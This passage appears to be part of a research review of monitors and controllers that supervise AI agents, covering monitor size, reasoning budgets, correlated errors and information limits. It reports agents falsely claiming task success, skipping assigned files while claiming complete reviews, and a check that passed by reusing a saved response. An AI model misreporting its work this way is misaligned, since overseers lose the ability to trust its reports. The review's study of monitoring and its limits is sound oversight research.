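False alarms did almost no damage in this test. Their average effect on successful runs was between 0.0 and +0.8 points. This is partly because Canale and Soulis kept only successes that the worker could repeat in at least four of five replays. The test therefore provides little evidence about fragile runs, such as those that MiniMax-M2.1 lost when the 0.6-billion-parameter critic interrupted it.

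### Why these results don't isolate size

Canale and Soulis give no parameter counts, so their results can't be plotted against model size. They also did not test the flagship models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 live. Their results show that a small monitor can match or beat some other models, but don't establish whether it can match the largest ones.

The monitors also did very different amounts of reasoning. The top two monitors wrote at least three times as many tokens per check as the others, while Sol wrote the fewest even at its highest setting. The ranking by tokens is almost the same as the ranking by net score, so reasoning might explain the results better than size does. More reasoning also raises the price of a run. DeepSeek wrote about 79,000 tokens per run and Sol about 8,600, so a small model that is cheap per token may not be cheap per run.

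DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs. When it monitored those runs, it was the same size as the worker, so any benefit had to come from something other than size. One likely explanation is that it worked with extended reasoning switched off but monitored with it at the highest setting. It may also have been unusually good or bad at detecting its own mistakes. Canale and Soulis don't report its monitoring results separately for each worker.

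A monitor could in principle have scored well by recognising the worker's style. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones, so a monitor that never raised an alarm on Qwen's runs would have avoided most false alarms. To check this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the monitors six more successful runs by the weaker workers. The monitors raised false alarms on 8% of their readings of successful runs by the weaker workers and 18% of their readings of Qwen's, the opposite of what this shortcut would produce.

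Even without these problems, five monitors and 87 runs are not much evidence. The confidence intervals on the net scores extend about 9 points either way, and only 3 of the 10 differences between pairs of monitors were significant. All the runs used the same simulated business and fairly small worker models.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Developers often judge a possible monitor by showing it failed runs and asking what went wrong. Canale and Soulis tested how well this predicts live performance. They also showed four of the five live monitors the same 62 failing runs afterwards, in full, and told them that the runs had failed. As in the live test, each monitor could replace one action.

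| Model | Effect after the run | Effect live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's gap is statistically significant (p = 0.002). A developer who compared Sol and Haiku only on failed runs would have picked Sol, although Haiku did slightly better live.

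When working live, Sol could intervene only before irreversible actions. In 90% of its later diagnoses, it named one of those places, and its corrections there gained 48.2 points on average. Having fewer places to intervene live therefore doesn't explain the gap.

A more likely reason is that Sol intervened too early. Its average live intervention came 31% of the way through the run, the earliest of the five monitors. In 40% of runs, it intervened before the step it named when it examined the run afterwards. 81% of its interventions made the worker read a document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other monitors. If Sol makes the worker read the refund policy before its first refund, the worker can still apply the policy wrongly ten steps later, when Sol has already used its only intervention. This approach might have worked better in a test that allowed several interventions.

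Another experiment kept the same model and changed only the step it corrected. When Canale and Soulis forced Sol to correct the final step of each failed run, its effect fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points (p = 0.004). By comparison, the effects of the 13 models that examined the failed runs ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points, and none of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

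A model that is good at finding an error isn't necessarily good at correcting it. In 87% of runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but its corrections ranked eighth. A test that only measured how well models locate the error would have ranked it first.

### More reasoning from the same model

More reasoning helped Claude Haiku 5.5 a lot. At the "high" setting, it wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens per diagnosis, and its corrections raised success by 32.3 points. At "max", it wrote about 47,600 tokens per diagnosis, and its corrections raised success by 47.4 points. The difference of 15.2 points, calculated before rounding, was significant (p = 0.011) and would move Haiku from last to fourth among the 13 models.

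GPT-6.1 Sol gained much less. Going from about 280 to 3,400 reasoning tokens raised its score from 40.6 to 45.2, though the gain could be due to chance. Across all 13 models, those that reasoned longer tended to score higher, but the relationship was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

These results make it harder to compare sizes. The four Claude models ran at the "high" setting, where Haiku scored 32.3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 38.4, Opus 5.5 scored 42.9 and the flagship Fable 5.1 scored 36.1. Scores rise up to Opus and then fall, and Haiku at "max" did better than any of the others at "high". The larger models might have gained just as much from "max", but Canale and Soulis could not afford to run them at that setting.

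Both reasoning comparisons took place after the run, so they don't show how much extra reasoning would help a live monitor. The extra reasoning could also be expensive. Haiku made about 11 checks per run in the live test. At 47,600 tokens per check, it would produce more than 500,000 tokens per run, compared with about 19,000 at the setting it used.

### Six controllers for one coding agent

In *LoopArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the worker fixed and changed the model that directed it. After each round of work, a separate copy of the worker's model summarised the progress. The model under test, which they call the controller, then gave the worker its next assignment, asked for a check, or ended the run. The controller does more than monitor, because it directs every round even when nothing has gone wrong.

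The worker was Qwen3.7-Plus, and each controller guided it through 80 long programming tasks three times. Wang and colleagues also ran the worker alone and with a program that only repeated the original goal after each round. In a separate test, the controllers had to choose the best of four possible next assignments in 160 situations.

| Controller | Best assignment chosen | Full tasks completed | Estimated cost per run |
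|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5% | $2.61 |
| Repeated goal | – | 31.3% | $9.47 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.1% | 33.8% | $11.58 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.6% | 34.2% | $12.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6% | 28.3% | $32.66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 24.2% | $11.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.9% | 36.3% | $34.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.3% | 33.8% | $20.63 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, so it is small by current standards. With it as the monitor, the worker succeeded in 81 of 240 runs, the same number as with Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.5, the worker succeeded in 87, but a difference of six runs could easily be chance. At these prices, choosing GPT-5.5 over Qwen would cost about $920 for each additional success.

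The strongest controller did much better than the others on one set of tasks, a difference that the overall figures don't show. On 21 tasks from SlopCodeBench, where the worker builds a program in stages and every stage has to pass, the worker succeeded in 16 of 63 runs with GPT-5.5 as its controller and in 10 with Opus 4.8. It succeeded in 5 with the small Qwen model, the same as with no controller. This is the clearest case of stronger models giving better guidance during a run, although 21 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. On LoopsBench, the worker succeeded in 56 of 90 runs with the small Qwen model, 52 with GPT-5.5 and 49 with Opus 4.8. It succeeded in 53 when the controller only repeated the goal, so model-written assignments added little there.

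Choosing good individual assignments did not guarantee success over a whole run. On questions from SlopCodeBench, Qwen3.7-Plus picked the best assignment 82.5% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 87.5%. Yet the worker succeeded in only 6 of the 63 full runs when Qwen3.7-Plus directed it.

GLM 5.2's low score is partly due to its settings. It hit the output length limit in 15% of its responses on full tasks, usually before writing any instruction. Wang and colleagues counted those runs as failures, so a higher limit or a lower reasoning setting might have improved its score.

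DeepSeek's result is also a reason not to choose a monitor from one benchmark. A later version of the model did very well in *ReplayRCA*, but the version tested here was barely better than no controller and was one of the most expensive. The price of a monitor's calls can also be a poor guide to the total cost. DeepSeek's calls cost only 15 cents per run, but the worker took 331 turns under its guidance, compared with 224 under the small Qwen model.

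Wang and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker, using four of the controllers and 20 of the tasks. The two Qwen controllers again did better than the DeepSeek and GLM controllers, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend entirely on one worker.

### Other systems that change the model

Lin and colleagues ran SupervisorAgent with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on the GAIA benchmark and report that it saved tokens with all three. They attribute the smaller savings with Qwen3-235B to weaker models making more basic errors, such as malformed tool calls, which trigger more supervision. Those errors are made by the workers, so the workers' model probably changed along with the monitor's. The test therefore suggests that the design works with different models, but it doesn't show how much the monitor's ability matters.

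The SupervisorAgent ablations kept the model fixed and removed parts of the monitor. On the 30 tasks that used the most tokens, the full system solved 14, compared with 12 without SupervisorAgent. Removing either error correction or guidance on inefficiency also lowered the score to 12. This fits the idea that the form of the intervention matters, but the difference is only two tasks.

A stronger model did help in *CockpitHAT* (2026), a system that analyses failed runs to find which agent was responsible and at which step. Replacing Seed-1.8 with Seed-2.0-Pro, a more capable model from the same family, raised accuracy at identifying the agent from 72.4% to 77.9% and the step from 32.8% to 37.8%. This is a fairly clean comparison of capability because the rest of the system stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4, from a different family, was best at identifying the agent (81.0%) but worst at finding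 the step (27.6%). The study scored answers against labels after the run, and *ReplayRCA* suggests that such scores don't always predict whether a model can fix the failure.

Process reward models score each step of another model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), developers use them to guide training and to improve answers through extra computation when a model responds. The survey lists the cost of labelling steps and poor transfer between subjects among the main obstacles, which is consistent with Vasudev and colleagues' explanation for their larger critic's results.

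SWE-PRM applies the idea to a coding agent while it works. The reproduction by Wang, Lyu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for both workers, so it compares only the workers. Kaynar and colleagues also did not vary the size of their monitor for tool faults.

### Giving the stronger model the task instead

Developers can also have a stronger model take over the work. *LEASH* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer. The weak agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, completed 41.2% of tasks with a manager component. Handing uncertain cases to a stronger agent raised the completion rate to 67.9% and the average cost from $0.14 to $0.41. Monitoring after the handover raised the completion rate to 73.7% and added less than one cent to the average cost.

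Most of the gain, about 27 points, came from changing the worker, so it isn't evidence that stronger models make better monitors. It does suggest comparing a larger monitor with a better worker before paying for either. The monitoring stage added nearly six points. The gain was larger on tasks that triggered an intervention, where success was 64.5% with monitoring and 48.4% without it.

### Working out what a larger monitor is worth

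If a better monitor rescues more failing runs and causes no extra disruptions, then

extra successes per run = baseline failure rate × difference in effect on failing runs.

If a worker fails 20% of the time, replacing a monitor that gains 30.6 points on failing runs with one that gains 45.5, the lowest and highest effects in *ReplayRCA*, would add about three successes per 100 runs. If the better monitor costs 10 cents more per run, each additional success costs about $3.40, or about $13 if the worker fails only 5% of the time. These figures are optimistic because the failures in *ReplayRCA* were ones the workers made repeatedly, while a real workload also includes failures that would disappear on a second attempt.

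A fair test of size would use models from one family and give them the same information and the same number of chances to intervene. It would also vary the reasoning setting separately, to compare a small model using more reasoning with a large one using less. Replaying recorded failures is a good first stage because every model starts from the same state. Canale and Soulis estimate that it takes about 84 failing runs to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two models, and about 337 for a 5-point difference. The best model then needs a live pilot, because a model can do well on finished runs and much worse on live ones, as GPT-6.1 Sol did.

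### What each study varied and held fixed

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Main limitation for judging size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues | critic size, 0.6B or 14B | training data and, in one pair, all training settings | 21 test tasks, and no live runs with the 14B critic |
| *Trust No Tool* | six trained models, 7B to 32B | training procedure and input format | several model families |
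| Canale and Soulis, live test | monitor model | recorded runs, instructions, one intervention per run | unknown sizes and unequal reasoning |
| Canale and Soulis, reasoning test | reasoning setting | model and failed runs | only after the run |
| Wang and colleagues | controller model | worker, tools, tasks and limits | mostly unknown sizes, and the controller directs every round |
| Lin and colleagues, model swap | model behind the system | design of the monitor | the workers' model probably changed too |
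| Lin and colleagues, ablations | parts of the monitor | model | no change in size |
| *CockpitHAT* | model that analyses the failure | rest of the analysis system | only after the run, scored against labels |
| *LEASH* | handover and later monitoring | weak agent | the handover changes who does the work |

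## Giving the monitor better evidence and independence from the worker

Developers can also improve a monitor without making it larger. They can separate it from the worker, so it is less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes, and they can give it evidence that the worker's account leaves out.

### Workers' own claims of success

The easiest way to find out whether a run succeeded is to ask the worker. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing spreadsheets and images. They compared UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker open model, with a system built on Qwen3.7-Plus. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

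| | Qwen3.7-Plus system | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |
| Claimed success after succeeding | 92% | 85% |
| Claimed success after failing | 90% | 48% |

The stronger worker had a tool for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 model calls. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and then reported that the task was done. The worker's claims were right 88% of the time in runs of up to ten steps and 41% in runs of more than fifty.

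The share of success claims that are correct depends heavily on how often the worker succeeds, which complicates Kumar and colleagues' use of the drop from 80.7% to 44.9% as a reason not to rely on self-reports. If the Qwen system had claimed success on every task, it would still have been right 80.3% of the time, so its claims carried almost no information. UI-TARS's claims were wrong more often but better distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Its declarations of failure may not have saved much time, though. The 214 runs with a success claim and the 147 that hit the 100-step limit account for all 361 runs, so the declarations probably came mostly from runs that hit the limit anyway.

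Strong workers also tend to check their work badly. *CLI-Universe* (2026) sorted failed command-line runs by main cause. Poor or missing verification was the largest category for all four of the strongest workers, at 47% to 60% of failures. A weaker agent more often got stuck in loops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. For a strong worker, then, checking whether the task is finished may be more useful than looking for loops.

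### An alarm based on behaviour

Kumar and colleagues built an alarm, also called CURA, that ignores the worker's claims and measures its behaviour. It makes no language-model calls. At each step, a program computes six numbers:

- how often the worker has recently written phrases such as "different approach" or "not working";
- how much text the worker produced;
- how far the step departs from typical steps in successful runs;
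- how unexpected the new screen is;
- how much the screen differs from earlier ones;
- how varied the screens in the run have been.

The program puts these on a common scale and adds them into a score Sₜ, where higher means riskier. It then keeps a running total, starting from zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. If the scores are 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, −0.5 and 3.0, W goes 0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.5, 4.0. The effect of a single odd step soon fades, but several close together add up.

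Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to build the score. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm stays below a chosen limit.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
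| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. It also applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false alarm rate tripled.

Much of CURA's signal comes from failing runs being longer. At the 10% limit, it caught 41% of the 71 failures in a held-out test, while an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%, a difference of about five failures. At the 5% limit, the simpler alarm caught slightly more.

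These results directly concern looping, but loops were only a small part of the problem. Six of the Qwen system's failures hit the step limit, and four of those were loops. In three, the worker reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps and tried macros or scripts in between. A rule that looked for recurring sequences of actions agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged a worker that was formatting cells one at a time and missed workers that rotated through different wrong approaches. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, but none on media-player or document tasks, where the worker usually made a quick mistake and confidently stopped.

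In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and let Claude Opus 5 step in whenever CURA raised an alarm. CURA raised an alarm in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Rerunning all 70 with Opus 5 as the planner also solved 23. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that CURA had flagged, and 8 failed, for a net gain of 15 tasks. But they reran all 70 failures and only the flagged successes, and they did not rerun the failures without intervention to measure how many would have succeeded by chance. Kumar and colleagues estimate that ordinary variation could account for 13 of the 23 successes.

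### A separate monitor using the same model

*Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) compared self-monitoring with an external monitor. The task was to design a 400-volt battery pack with as much capacity as possible, within limits on size and temperature. A program evaluated each design and returned the results to the worker. Each set-up attempted the task 30 times.

In the self-monitoring version, the worker received a summary of its progress. It had to state whether it was improving, stalling or regressing, identify what was holding it back, and plan its next step. In the external version, a second model made this assessment and sent the worker advice. The worker and the second model were both Gemini 3.1 Pro.

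| Monitoring | Average capacity | Average number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 Ah | 9.1 |
| Self-monitoring | 106.1 Ah | 9.1 |
| External monitor | 141.2 Ah | 9.4 |

The external monitor's advantage over self-monitoring was statistically significant (p = 0.005) and can't come from a more capable model. Without monitoring, the worker often dealt with overheating by spacing the cells further apart, which left room for fewer cells. Adding cells in parallel is better. Each cell's heat is I²R, where I is its current and R its resistance, so doubling the number of parallel cells halves each cell's current and cuts its heat to a quarter. It also doubles the pack's capacity. None of the final designs made without monitoring reached about 6,000 cells, compared with 9 of 30 with self-monitoring and 20 of 30 with the external monitor.

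This is fairly direct evidence about stalled reasoning, because the monitor had to detect when the worker had stopped improving. The experiment did not test loops or tool misuse, and it used only one task. The external version also had an extra model call in each round, and Xu and colleagues measured resource use by the number of designs rather than by tokens. Some of the gain could therefore come from more reasoning rather than from independence. Giving the self-monitoring worker an extra call would help separate the two effects.

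*VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that a second copy of the same model can help because it can concentrate on testing particular claims, look up evidence the worker never checked, and use a list of past mistakes. The design of the verifier also matters. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, used Llama 3.3 70B in two verifiers and compared their verdicts with human labels on 450 runs. The verifier that received all the worker's actions and the success criteria in a single prompt was less accurate than the platform's purpose-built verifier and accepted runs too readily.

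### Models from the same family share mistakes

A monitor that uses the worker's model may also share its blind spots. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. One model solved each problem, and another judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the benefit as

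gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of 22 points. If the checker makes many of the same mistakes as the model and accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 6 points.

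Checkers from a different family gave the largest gains on average, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models, for example, did this in 96% of their outputs.

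*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related bias when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overestimated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own provider or family.

Using a different provider reduces the problem without removing it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges made the same errors and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

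10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

which matches their estimate. A panel of ten therefore provides about as much information as three or four independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even between two different kinds of judge, and when it switched to each vendor's more expensive model.

These studies all tested judgments of finished work, so they provide only indirect evidence about loops and tool use in a live run. Using a monitor from another model family is still a sensible default if it costs about the same, but it isn't essential, since the battery monitor helped despite using the same model as the worker.

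### When the run doesn't contain the answer

Even an independent monitor can fail if nothing in its input shows whether the worker is succeeding. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked a worker to edit a website to get more people to sign up. After each change, a simulation calculated the number of signups from features such as the page's size and the number of steps in the form. The worker could not see the simulation.

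Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, using each in three runs of six changes. The counts are calculated from their published rates. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Who or what decided | Changes kept | Kept changes that lowered signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | 18 of 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 9 of 18 | 4 | 86.7 |
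| The simulated signups | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113.0 |

The worker claimed that all 54 of its changes were improvements, but 56% were not. The stronger model was more selective, but it rejected three of the eight changes that did increase signups. It once approved a redesigned banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy.

The same model made no such errors on a second task, where the goal was a list of visible requirements that it could check in the files, such as an email field and a form with exactly three steps. On the signup task, it could work out the page's size but not how much size mattered in the simulation.

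This is the most direct evidence here about stalled work, but it comes from a small pilot. The last row is also zero by definition, because that version kept only changes that raised signups. Park and Choi conclude that a better judge isn't enough when success depends on facts outside the run. Their simulation supports this partly by design, since it used hidden weights that nobody could have learned from the files. An outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. Signups rose when the worker removed email verification, but the model had rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts.

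### Why more ability can't supply missing information

Xu (2026) makes the same point mathematically in *The Oversight Gap*, using a different failure. An assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for the delivery address on file. The monitor must decide whether the assistant gave that customer's own address or leaked someone else's. If both are ordinary addresses, the conversation looks the same either way.

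Let A be the set of conversations that a monitor approves. It approves a clean conversation with probability P₀(A) and a leak with probability P₁(A). Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean conversations it approves and the share of leaks it blocks:

½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between P₀(A) and P₁(A) that any choice of A can produce. If clean and leaking conversations look identical, TV is 0 and every monitor scores 50%. If half of the leaks can be recognized, for example because they state a blood type as the address, TV is 0.5 and the best possible score is 75%. A more capable monitor can choose A better, but it can't change P₀ or P₁.

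Xu tested what helps detect leaks, using up to nine models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a second run, the program repeated the same request after changing the other customer's data. If the address in the answer changed too, it must have come from that customer's data. The table gives the average balanced accuracy on leaks that look like normal answers.

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
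|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| One run and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the "one run" row, the monitor with the rule had to predict the second run. Its prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time, because it usually repeated the value it had already seen. The two bottom rows show that information alone isn't enough either, because many models didn't identify what to compare.

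When the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence telling them to check the type raised the average for the seven models tested both ways from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no clear link between a model's ability and its score, but nine models are too few to detect a moderate one. Newer models might well make better use of visible clues, but they would still score 50% when there are none.

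The experiment tested data leaks, so it bears on tool misuse only by analogy. A version with simulated tool calls over 16 turns gave similar results: 49.8% for one run and 86.3% for two runs with the rule. The argument does apply to the truncated revenue table described earlier, since a complete three-row table could have produced the same tool result. Loops are different because repeated calls are visible in a single run.

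A second run can also do harm if it repeats an action such as a payment, though repeating a search is safe. The developer must also decide which parts of the replies to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean conversations, because the assistant worded its replies differently each time.

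### Organising the evidence in a long run

Monitors sometimes overlook evidence that is in the run. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether organising a run helps the monitor find important decisions the worker made without asking. A program splits the run into paragraphs and tool calls with their results. It groups these into units that link a user's request to the worker's actions and response, and sorts the units by task. Every item keeps a reference to its place in the original run. The program makes no model calls, so any improvement must come from how it presents the evidence.

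One test used 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the worker had done. The monitor saw each session only up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to and the evidence for it. In one session, the worker's clean-up routine would have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep.

| Monitor | Found relevant evidence in the original run | Found relevant evidence in the organised run |
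|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% |

All eight models improved by about six points on average. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be chance, and because all eight models read the same sessions, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Within the GPT-5.6 family, organising the run made a bigger difference than switching from Luna to Sol.

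For three of the models, the average success rate fell from 66.7% on the shortest third of sessions to 42.2% on the longest third. Organising the longest sessions raised the success rate on them by 10.8 points. The drop on long sessions may help explain why some judges in *ScopeJudge* caught fewer violations when they read the whole run.

Better evidence sometimes helped the monitor locate a problem without helping it explain the problem. In another test, the monitor looked for five changes to a code repository that broke the written specification but passed the existing tests. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60.

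Sun and colleagues also added the system to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one, a clear case of tool misuse, the worker's check of an online service passed because the check reused a saved response and never contacted the service. In all five tasks, Codex reported the problem only when the system was switched on. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how often it helps. None of the tests measured whether workers completed more tasks.

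### Replacing the monitor with random guesses

Better evidence is worth providing only if the monitor's judgments affect the outcome. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a monitor with random guesses. The system in the paper automatically designs teams of agents. After it tries a design, a monitor reads the log and marks which of nine failures occurred, including repeated steps and weak verification. The system uses these marks and a written warning to improve the next design.

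The random version marked each failure as present 11% of the time, regardless of what the log contained, and sent a matching standard warning. Another test removed the warnings. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems), with and without attacks on the agents.

| Warnings | MMLU | MMLU, under attack | MATH | MATH, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
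| From the monitor | 83.0% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Random | 81.2% | 79.7% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| None | 78.4% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 46.9% |

Having the monitor guess at random lowered scores by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The MMLU percentages mostly fit a test of 153 questions, so the drop there is about three or four questions. Under attack, random warnings did much better than none, perhaps because even a mistaken warning led the system to add safeguards. On MMLU, the random monitor also did at least as well as three of the four alternative monitors that Yue and colleagues tried.

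This doesn't mean that a live monitor could guess at random and still help. The monitor in *AutoRAS* guided the search for a design and never intervened in a run, so its mistakes could average out over many trials. In the live trial by Vasudev and colleagues, intervening at random moments lowered the success rate.
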